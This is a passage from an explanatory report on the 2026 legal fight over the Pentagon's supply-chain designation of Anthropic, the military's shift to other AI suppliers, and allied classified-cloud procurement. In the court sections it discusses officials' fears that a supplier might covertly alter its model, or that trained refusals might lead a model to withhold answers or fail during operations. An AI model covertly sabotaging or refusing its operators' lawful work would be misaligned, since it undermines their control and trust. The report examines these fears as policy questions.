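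Lin found direct evidence in officials' writings. A day after Amodei's public statement, Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" to explain why the risk had grown. Nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute reached the press, although the company had kept the same two limits throughout its work there.

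The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin used one of the government's own filings against it, in which its lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might secretly change the model whatever rights the contract gave the department. If so, signing would not have removed that fear, and Anthropic's refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

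When the government manages its own employees and contractors, courts give it more freedom and weigh their speech against its need to run its operations. Lin decided that this looser test did not apply, because ordering private companies to shun Anthropic went far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would also win under the looser test.

The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the FASCSA designation. Katsas wrote that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

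Lin was judging the two social media posts as well as a formal designation, and the posts are the strongest evidence of retaliation. The refusal can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, and Lin agreed that the department may choose its own AI supplier. But the refusal does not explain why a housing regulator or a company's advertising staff had to stop using Claude. The disagreement over the formal designations is harder to explain, because Hegseth made both on the same day and in the same dispute.

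### Notice and a chance to reply

The Constitution also requires due process, which usually means the government must warn a person and hear their reply before taking something from them. Lin held that Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for government work without any such warning. Lin added that an early hearing would have been useful because Michael's memo depended on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could have corrected. Secrecy did not justify skipping these steps, since the government had filed its whole record on the public docket.

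Lin relied partly on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier in a case brought by Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that the government must normally give a company notice and the unclassified reasons before applying such a label, unless it can show a specific need for urgency. The court sent Hesai's listing back to the Pentagon without cancelling it.

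The D.C. Circuit decided that notice after the fact was enough in Anthropic's case. The department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons, and had then given it a fair chance to contest them. FASCSA expressly allows this sequence in urgent cases.

The weak point in the Pentagon's case is its claim of urgency. It banned other contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, as Anthropic told the appeals court in March. Officials can answer that removing a model from live operations takes time, and that a danger can be urgent before a safe replacement is ready. That explains the phase-out better than it explains why the department could not have given Anthropic a few days to reply.

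### Procedure and pretext

Section 3252 required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough. He declared that none was available, but Lin found no discussion of any alternative in the record. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and did not include the required explanation. The obvious alternative was simply to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with that.

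The department had also broken its own regulation, which still required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, even though Congress had removed that step from the law in 2024. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment instead. He said a reorganisation had moved supply-chain assessments for AI to his office, but nobody had changed the regulation.

Lin then considered whether the officials believed their stated reasons. The evidence that they did not included the Defense Production Act threat, the "very close" email, and the government's later interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. In April, Amodei discussed collaborating on Mythos with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency was deploying it. Lin thought nobody would treat a suspected saboteur this way, and held the section 3252 designation arbitrary as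 well as unlawful.

A defender of the department could reply that large governments often act inconsistently, and that an official may consider a supplier too risky for weapons but still want its help finding software flaws. This reply is fair for Mythos but weaker for the email, because Michael wrote both the email and the memo.

In the California case, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also found that several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had taken only interim steps, which one of Anthropic's claims could not be used to challenge. The judgment cancels the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's announcement, and a permanent injunction stops the agencies from carrying out the president's directive. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day pause.

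### The two sides and the dissent

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including those from former military leaders, employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and the Industry Trade Associations (2026). The only brief supporting the government came from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, who argued that officials answerable to the president and the public must decide how the country fights. After the California judgment, AFPI said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

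The government's case is strongest when the model is already part of a weapon or command system. A commander has to know in advance what the system will do, but no one can tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and testing covers only a sample of situations. A supplier that trains moral judgements into its product, and disagrees with the buyer about which missions are acceptable, adds a doubt that the buyer cannot remove by inspecting the model. If the secretary decides that the doubt is too great, a court has little expertise to justify overruling him, and a mistake could get people killed. On this view, Anthropic's openness and sincerity hardly matter, because good motives would not make a weapon's failure less harmful.

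Anthropic's supporters can accept nearly all of that and still object to the designation. A buyer that doubts a product can stop buying it. Congress created the exclusion powers for dangers that ordinary purchasing does not catch, such as hidden code or a supplier under foreign control, but Anthropic had stated its two limits in the contract. All the main laboratories train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has ruled out similar uses to Anthropic. If trained refusals create the risk, officials would have to explain why OpenAI's models are safe enough. The government can answer that the law permits exclusion without requiring it, so the secretary may accept a risk from a supplier that has agreed to his terms.

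Henderson's dissent focused on how the majority's reading would affect other suppliers. According to MeriTalk, she wrote that a contractor will have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. The majority relied on the statute's wording: Congress wrote "any person" when it could have written "adversary", as it had eight years earlier in the Pentagon's law.

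The committee reports behind FASCSA support Henderson's view of the law's purpose, because all their examples involve spying, hidden access or disruption. The statute's wording favours the majority on who can be a risk, but it is less clear on what counts as manipulation. The weakest part of the government's case is the claim that no milder measure would work. Its lawyers told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That is a serious point, but Michael had not mentioned it in the memo. Anthropic raised the same objection in the D.C. Circuit, and the majority rejected it.

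### What contractors had to do

Problems for companies that sell to the military began with Hegseth's post. Law firms told clients that it might be best to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

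The government's lawyers conceded in Lin's court that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. They asked the court to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote. But Hegseth never withdrew the order, and at the March hearing the government's lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin therefore treated it as binding. She also noted that the department could enforce it without any legal basis by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

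An invented shipbuilder, Corrow Marine, shows how far the post went beyond the two designations. Its staff use Claude for four kinds of work.

| Use of Claude at Corrow Marine | Hegseth's post of 27 February | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software for a Navy command system | Forbidden | Forbidden until the spring injunction | Forbidden |
| Drafting an ordinary parts manual under a Navy contract | Forbidden | Generally outside its reach | Forbidden |
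| Preparing reports for a civilian agency | Forbidden | Outside its reach | Outside its reach |
| Writing advertisements for ferries | Forbidden | Outside its reach | Outside its reach |
| Position in early December 2026 | Cancelled by the California court | Cancelled by the California court | In force |

The president separately directed civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, so Corrow's third use could also have caused trouble before Lin suspended the directive.

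The California victory therefore gave defence contractors limited relief because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed, the government "only had to win once". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the FASCSA order as an active requirement. They have to find where they use Claude on Pentagon work, including inside other companies' products, and remove it. They should also expect contracting officers and larger contractors to ask them to certify that they have done so, and should read those requests closely. A request that covers the whole company goes further than the order, and a supplier that signs it could make a false statement if its accounts office has even one Claude subscription.

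Indirect use is the hardest part. A small firm may buy a coding tool without knowing which laboratory's model it uses, and the maker may switch models without telling customers. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" on products that already contained work done with Claude. A company can easily remove Claude from a laptop, but it is much less clear what it should do about a year of software that Claude helped to write.

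The ruling has also worried suppliers with no connection to Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, calls the decision "troubling" and warns of uncertainty for contractors. That concern does not depend on siding with Anthropic, because any company that sells the military a product with built-in limits now has to consider whether an official could describe those limits as manipulation.

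### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a "rehearing en banc"). A majority of the court's active judges must vote to grant a rehearing, and appeals courts rarely grant one. Two days later, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The full court might take the case for this reason too, because the panel's reading of "manipulate" will govern every future FASCSA challenge and no other appeals court can disagree.

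Former officials filed a brief in October, and the government filed its reply on 18 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in its mid-November update, and the court does not appear to have announced a decision since. The request does not suspend the FASCSA designation. If the full court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

On the day of Lin's July hearing, lawmakers were also considering language in the annual defence bill that would forbid the government to designate a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account. If the language amended only section 3252, it would write Lin's reading into that law and leave the FASCSA designation unchanged.

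## The eight companies listed for classified networks, and the move away from Claude, May to December 2026

On 1 May 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits were in their early stages, the Pentagon announced that other companies would put their AI on its classified networks. Its press release that morning listed Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business), Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

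The final version, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, said the eight companies would deploy their products at Impact Level 6, which covers Secret data, and at "Impact Level 7", the semi-official label for more highly classified systems. The companies had agreed to "lawful operational use", the standard that Anthropic had refused. The department added that American leadership in AI depends on developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", apparently a comment on Anthropic's absence.

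In the announcement, officials gave no prices, model names or dates for when the products would reach users. Noury, of Military Times, asked about the financial terms and got no immediate answer. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details, so some of the eight "agreements" were not yet contracts.

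The Pentagon has not published the full contract terms, which may contain more than the phrase "lawful operational use" suggests. On 8 July OpenAI published principles covering its existing defence work. Besides the limits it had already announced on mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, it said its contracts allow no use of its technology for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ban on automated decisions goes further than the limits that led to Anthropic's exclusion. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon accepted these limits as binding or regards them as describing what the law already forbids.

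### What each company supplies

Emil Michael told CNBC that day that the department had looked for suppliers of open-source and proprietary models, and for infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. He called the open-source part a new effort. The eight companies do different things, and several need one another's products.

| Company | Main contribution | Classified work before May 2026 |
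|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud | Hosted Claude for Palantir at level 6, and offered it in a Top Secret cloud |
| Microsoft | Cloud | Had a level 6 cloud, and installed GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud in 2024 |
| Oracle | Cloud | Advertised level 6, Top Secret and special-access environments |
| Google | Gemini models and cloud | Held a place on the 2022 cloud contract, which covers Secret and Top Secret data |
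| OpenAI | GPT models | Reached Top Secret systems through Microsoft |
| SpaceX | Grok models, through its takeover of xAI | xAI had agreed in February to classified use |
| NVIDIA | AI chips, and some open-weight models | Supplied chips and software to companies that run clouds |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | A newer startup, with NVIDIA among its investors |

Of the eight companies, Oracle most clearly already had the infrastructure it needed. Edwards reported that Oracle says it runs ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers. OpenAI reached classified users through another company's cloud, and Reflection would presumably have to do the same, since a young company is unlikely to have its own buildings cleared for Secret work. The department did not say who would host Grok.

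### A place on the list and a security authorisation

DISA authorises individual services, but the May list names companies, so a company could be on the list without having any service authorised at level 6. DISA does not authorise services at level 7, because its scale stops at Secret. Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for both kinds of network, but DefenseScoop reported in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* that it was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation or some were on a faster path towards it. Pentagon spokespeople did not answer DefenseScoop's request for more information.

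The list also gives little indication of how soon a given model will be available. If Amazon or Microsoft already has an authorised service, a military office can usually add a laboratory's model to it after the lighter "Assess Only" review that the Pentagon introduced in July 2025. A laboratory that wants to run its own service at level 6 needs a sponsor, clearances for the company and its staff, and an assessment. The press release would list both laboratories in the same way, though one might be months ahead of the other.

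Being listed still matters commercially because it shows military buyers that senior officials want these suppliers and that the argument over terms is settled, at least in public. The list also gave the department suppliers to take over the work Claude had been doing.

### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon had until 1 September to remove Claude. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reports that officials across the government widely considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors', and that military staff had been slow to stop using them. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

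Much of the work ran through Maven Smart System, a Palantir-operated platform that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Analysts use it to search satellite images and drone footage. Maven then passed the material to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, and officials often used the results in one-page briefs for their superiors. These details come from *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

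On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved. He said Palantir had finished moving Maven "months ago" and that the rest would be done by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael did not say what the figure measured. It could refer to systems, users or prompts, which could represent very different amounts of work, and the remaining 10% could include the systems that are hardest to change.

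Michael mentioned ChatGPT and Grok as replacements. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own policy, and user preference is weak evidence of accuracy. The Pentagon does not yet have a standard test to settle the question. The fiscal 2026 defence act gives it until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so an important classified tool with a few dozen users might never have to be assessed.

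On 5 October a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", more than a month late. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same statement from a spokesperson. The BBC had asked because several people told it that Claude was still in wide use. They said the department had used Claude as recently as the previous week for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in military operations against Iran.

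That is hard to reconcile with a migration that was 90 per cent complete three weeks earlier, but the two accounts may not conflict. The BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven, and one had seen Palantir demonstrate the system earlier in the year, before the change that Michael described. The use in late September could have been in other systems, or Palantir may have made another model the default in Maven while leaving Claude available to some users. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, and several would not be named. Michael had an interest in reporting progress. The October statement is the best evidence that the work finished, but nobody outside the department has checked it.

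A source close to Palantir had told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded the opposite from the missed deadline. She told the BBC that such systems "are not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove once an organisation has built them in. A former senior defence official recalled concern inside the department about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. Seven months is probably quick for an organisation of that size, and the department already had alternatives under contract, but a commander who lost a model without warning during an operation could not wait even one month.

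### Exceptions to the exclusion

The phase-out allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude after February until September, which covers most of the reported use in the Iran war. But by May the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, a new Anthropic product with strong cyber abilities that the company had not yet released to the public. The NSA reportedly took it up after the ban, when it was supposed to be winding down its use of older Anthropic products.

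*“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) recounts Michael's explanation to CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because the model was especially good at finding and fixing software flaws. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees kept using Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy".

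The exception can be defended on practical grounds. An analyst who uses Mythos to look for software flaws can test each one it reports, so a wrong or withheld answer does limited damage. A targeting system has less room for error. The argument would be stronger if the department had issued a formal exemption with a stated scope and a responsible official. As things stand, a defence contractor has to remove Claude from its Pentagon work, while an agency of the same department has reportedly used a stronger Anthropic model.

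The October statement should cover the NSA if the department meant it literally. But when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer, ruling out "war activities", supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to support. That would allow continued use for finding software flaws or for office work.

Michael also described the dispute as broader than the court record supports. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Anthropic's public policy does forbid weapons design, but the California court found that only two limits were still in dispute.

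Other parts of the administration had warmed to Anthropic well before that interview. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Dario Amodei on 17 April, and Trump then called a deal "possible". In early September, Michael reaffirmed the exclusion after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company. Later that month, Trump met Amodei twice at the White House and praised him. None of this has changed the designation, which the appeals court upheld that month.

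### GenAI.mil after the launch

The department's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, was also short of suppliers for most of 2026. It had started with Google's Gemini in December 2025. Grok was due in early 2026, and the department signed up OpenAI in February, but neither company's model appeared until 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff could then choose between Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's assistant, all at impact level 5. Hegseth's January strategy had asked for the newest models within 30 days of their public release, but adding OpenAI took more than six months after it signed its deal.

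ChatGPT Mil came with chat, file uploads, shared projects and "custom GPTs", which are assistants that a user sets up for one repeated job, such as filling in travel forms. The department intends ChatGPT Mil for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and said more features would follow.

By the end of April, more than 1.3 million of about three million eligible staff had used GenAI.mil, entering "tens of millions" of prompts. That is about 15 to 75 prompts per person over five months, or fewer than four a week. Use varied widely, and some people may have tried the site only once. The Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all adopted the portal by early May, so staff probably use it more now than these figures suggest.

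Two officials spoke anonymously to Vincent in September about their experience. One refused to look at any document that staff had not run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. The other paid for Claude at home and said that 20 minutes with it there produced as much as four hours on government systems. This official said of GenAI.mil, "I can't build agents", and added that the portal could not be connected to an email inbox and had no API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to a model.

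The complaint about agents seems to contradict the department, which said in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. In July, GenAI.mil staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. The complaint and the department's statement can both be true if "agent" means something different in each. In many products, a custom assistant that answers questions from a folder of documents counts as an agent. The official seems to have wanted software that could open messages, update a spreadsheet and send a reply, which requires access to other systems. Security officials have more reason to be slow in approving such software.

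The department wants GenAI.mil at every level of classification. Andrew Mapes, then the acting deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network in the spring that it planned to offer the portal, with more models, at levels 6 and 7. The August additions were for level 5, and staff on Secret networks were still getting their models through tools such as Maven.

### Does a longer list make the Pentagon less dependent?

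Michael has said the Pentagon's reliance on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute. He argued that the leading laboratory changes often, and that troops would have been left with a worse tool if the chosen model had fallen behind. The department promises an "architecture" that prevents vendor lock, in which a customer cannot practically leave its supplier. President Trump ordered this in June in a memorandum (NSPM-11) that gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The Pentagon's exclusion of one of the leading makers fits awkwardly with that policy.

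Kahn supports the change for another reason. Users who can ask several models the same question learn that the answers differ, which makes them less likely to trust any one model too much. She also warned that the department must train users against "automation bias", the habit of leaving too much to the machine.

Having several suppliers also gives the department more bargaining power. When Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, Anthropic had some leverage over the terms, and removing the model was slow and disruptive for the department. A supplier has less leverage when it knows three others can do its job. This helps a buyer set its own terms and weakens any laboratory trying to hold the military to limits by contract.

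The eight companies are not independent sources of supply. OpenAI's and Reflection's models have to run on a cloud, and only a few companies have clouds authorised for Secret data. Most of those clouds depend heavily on NVIDIA's chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own. NVIDIA has also invested in Reflection. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional laboratory, and two rivals all offer their models through Halden's Secret cloud. An office that distrusts an answer from Larkfield's model can check it against the other two. But if Halden's data centre loses power, or an attacker exploits a flaw in the software that runs its chips, all three models stop working at once.

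The platform that hosts the models is another shared dependency. Palantir, which is not one of the eight companies, runs Maven. Its platform hosted Claude and then had to integrate Claude's replacements. Replacing Maven could be harder than replacing any model inside it, because analysts keep their data there and are used to working in it. The models might also fail in similar ways, since their makers train them on much of the same public text, so an office that gets the same answer from three models should not treat it as three independent opinions.

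The open-weight suppliers may do more to make the military independent of its vendors than another proprietary laboratory would. If the military holds its own copy of a model, the maker cannot withdraw it, and the military can move it from one cloud to another. The military would still need chips to run the model and would have to accept any remaining gap in quality between open and proprietary models.

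Government ownership of the machines would deal with the cloud problem more directly. The administration's 2027 budget request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It planned to get the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large defence bill of that kind was probably at a dead end, though he still hoped to find the money in "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Even with the money, the government would most likely fill its data centres with chips from the same companies.

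### What the fiscal 2027 defence bill would change

The annual defence bill is Congress's main chance to set rules for these suppliers. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own. On AI, Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate more inclined to require reports.

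Two of the Senate's provisions bear directly on the May agreements:

- Section 817 would make the Pentagon report "other transactions", the flexible agreements it used for the four laboratories in 2025, as publicly as ordinary contracts.
- Section 1637 would amend the Pentagon's purchasing rules so that companies could not use government data to train commercial models.

The department has not said whether the May deals are other transactions. If they are, section 817 could require it to disclose some of the prices and dates it withheld. Section 1637 might then not cover the deals, because the purchasing rules do not apply to prototype agreements. The protection would depend on what each company had agreed.

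The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants a study of how to make commercial software services available on classified networks. Its bill would require security standards for AI agents and a department-wide system for using them at scale. It would also write into law the process for reviewing autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with a list of prohibited uses. Anthropic and OpenAI put restrictions in their contracts partly because the department can rewrite its own policy. If Congress wrote some of those restrictions into law, "lawful use" would cover less, and suppliers would have less reason to ask for their own terms. The House would instead have the department update its weapons policy within a year, with procedures to identify the commander responsible for each use of force.

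Another proposal would help officials see which companies they depend on. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that would require a "bill of materials" listing every model in an AI product, including any foundation model the supplier bought from someone else. The amendment was not yet part of the bill at that stage. Contractors could have used such a list when they had to find out whether their tools contained Claude.

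In October the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will help classify documents. It hopes the system will one day be the single reference for all its original classification decisions, which determine which network a file belongs on. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that the Pentagon did not immediately say which models the system would use.

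A separate Senate bill addresses concentration among suppliers. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*, it would require competition for cloud and foundation-model contracts and let the government keep the rights to its own data. It would also direct the Pentagon to favour "multi-cloud" technology, which can run on more than one provider's machines, unless that is infeasible or a security risk. The bill comes closer than anything in the May announcement to addressing the weakness that the eight companies share.

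In November the two chambers were still negotiating the final defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The article covered another dispute between the military and its suppliers, over whether the services may repair equipment without the manufacturer. Both chambers' bills included repair provisions, but the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major changes would survive.

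## How Britain, Australia, NATO and Israel buy the same services, 2021 to 2026

Other governments buy cloud and AI services for secret work from several of the companies on the Pentagon's May list. Their suppliers answer to another country's government, a risk the Pentagon does not face. Britain, Australia, NATO and Israel classify information in broadly similar ways but differ over who approves a system. Only Israel is reported to have signed a contract that forbids its suppliers from cutting off service.

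### Britain's three tiers

Britain once had its own "Impact Levels" for cloud services, but dropped them seven months before DISA published the first edition of its guide. According to Digital Marketplace's *The G-Cloud Security Approach* (2014), a government blog post, the levels no longer served a purpose after the classification system changed that April to three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. At OFFICIAL, the government adopted common security principles and left each buyer to choose a suitable service and decide whether it needed more protection.

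The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sets Britain's tiers by the harm a leak would do and by who is likely to try to steal the information. OFFICIAL covers most of what the public sector produces, and staff need only a pre-employment check to see it. The tier therefore covers much of what the Pentagon divides among levels 2, 4 and 5.

The British government also lets departments keep OFFICIAL data in clouds outside the country, while DISA normally keeps defence data on American soil. Officials restated that permission in February 2025. In *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, Jarnecki (2025) takes this as a sign that civil servants had assumed the rules were stricter than they were.

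British policy requires SECRET information to be kept on secure networks with dedicated equipment. People with regular access need a Security Check, or the more thorough Developed Vetting for TOP SECRET. The policy sets nationality limits on individual documents, through markings such as "UK EYES ONLY", whereas DISA allows only US citizens to staff a level 6 service.

The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.5* (2024) warns officials that the most capable states could take SECRET information if they tried hard enough, and that departments have to accept some of that risk.

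### Who approves a British system

According to the same guidance, IT services at SECRET and TOP SECRET "must be accredited" against the threats expected at that tier. The guidance names no central body that, like DISA, clears cloud products for everyone. The Government Chief Security Officer sets the minimum controls, and each department applies them and may add more. A department needs that officer's formal agreement to go below the SECRET minimum, according to Cabinet Office advice on working at that tier.

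The Ministry of Defence has moved away from accreditation. Its IT organisation, Defence Digital, announced in a 2023 blog post, *Secure by Design*, that "the old MOD accreditation approach is stopping!" and complained that teams often added security at the end of a project.

Two months later the Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023) set out for suppliers what would replace accreditation. The senior official who owns a programme is now accountable for its security throughout its life. The former accreditors became "cyber security assessors", who independently judge whether the team has followed the policy. The team must satisfy both the owner and the assessor before the system handles the ministry's data. It must also review the risks at least every quarter. The notice also lets owners complete "accreditation activities" instead, so a SECRET system may well go through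 some of both processes.

The change resembles the risk construct that the Pentagon announced in 2025, except that an American authorising official can refuse to let a system run, while the British notice gives its assessors no explicit veto. Under the British notice, the owner who carries the security risk must also deliver the programme. The owner therefore has a reason to deal with weaknesses early, when they are easier to fix, but also a reason to play down any that turn up late.

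Under the notice's design advice, teams should identify their dependence on third parties and "plan for the failure of that third party". The ministry was probably thinking of bankruptcies and outages, but the same planning would help if an AI laboratory withdrew its model.

### Britain's cloud deals

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had arranged for Amazon to host top-secret material for GCHQ, MI5 and MI6. FedScoop's *AWS inks cloud contract with UK spy agencies* put the value at up to $1.4 billion over ten years. Amazon would hold the data in Britain but have no access to it. The agencies wanted to use more data analytics and AI in espionage, and the Ministry of Defence could use the system in joint operations. These terms come from people who spoke to the newspaper. Neither GCHQ nor Amazon would comment to Reuters (2021).

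The ministry announced its own deal, worth £400 million, in September 2025. Google Cloud would supply Google Distributed Cloud, an air-gapped system that keeps data on British territory and can run Google's AI tools (Google Cloud, 2025). Google would also recruit a dedicated team in Britain to manage it. Defence intelligence staff would use the system to share secure information with partners, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*.

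AFP's *UK announces £400 mn Google Cloud info contract* (2025) helps reconcile this with the ministry's promise that the data would stay under British control. The two countries can now run the same technology at the same classification, but the platform itself does not pass British data to the United States. Matching systems make it easier for allies to work together, but officials still decide what to send.

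Google said it was supporting the project in line with the ministry's own AI ethics policy, JSP 936. The customer writes the ethical rules and the supplier works to them, which is close to what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. Google mentioned no usage limits of its own in its announcement. The contract may contain some, but neither side has published it.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has reported on cloud technologies, but neither its report nor the government's reply is public. Starmer (2026) said in a written statement, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, that he received the report on 5 January and that the government replied on 6 March.

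### Australia

Australia grades its sensitive information OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes the process government customers use to assess a cloud provider, its services and the systems they run on those services. It uses the same NIST definitions of cloud computing as the Pentagon.

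Private assessors endorsed by the directorate do much of the testing under the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). An IRAP assessor checks a service against the government's security manual and writes a report, but does not approve the service. The customer's own authorising officer makes that decision after reading the report, except for TOP SECRET systems, where the directorate's head or a delegate decides. The directorate used to certify cloud services itself and list them, but it closed that scheme in 2020. An IRAP assessment is therefore closer to an American outside assessor's report than to a provisional authorisation, though vendors' advertising can make it sound like government approval.

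In July 2024 the Australian government chose Amazon to build a Top Secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over a decade. Amazon's Australian subsidiary will run it from three data centres in Australia, using security-cleared staff.

In December 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) added a second supplier, signing a "deed of standing offer" with Google for an air-gapped cloud. Such a deed sets the terms for any later orders. The department said Australia would keep control of critical defence assets and that every other detail was confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google attached conditions to military use of its models.

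### NATO

NATO classifies information at levels from NATO RESTRICTED to COSMIC TOP SECRET. A security accreditation authority, from NATO or a member state, approves the systems that hold this information. In November 2025, NATO's communications and information agency bought the same isolated Google product as Britain. According to Google Cloud (2025), the product will serve the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, where NATO and Ukrainian staff study the lessons of the war with Russia.

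Google promised in its announcement that the data would stay under the agency's direct control and "within NATO's sovereign territory" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). NATO has no territory of its own, so the data must be stored in a member state, under that state's laws.

Those national laws can hinder shared systems. One of Jarnecki's interviewees feared that Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024 and has few specific rules on government cloud, might pass laws that kept it out of the alliance's shared systems. Outside NATO, Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter aircraft together, but at one stage they could not run a shared digital platform because their rules on classification and encryption did not match. Suppliers use the word "sovereign" freely, but it does not resolve such conflicts, since Jarnecki found no agreed definition of a sovereign cloud in either NATO or the European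 Union.

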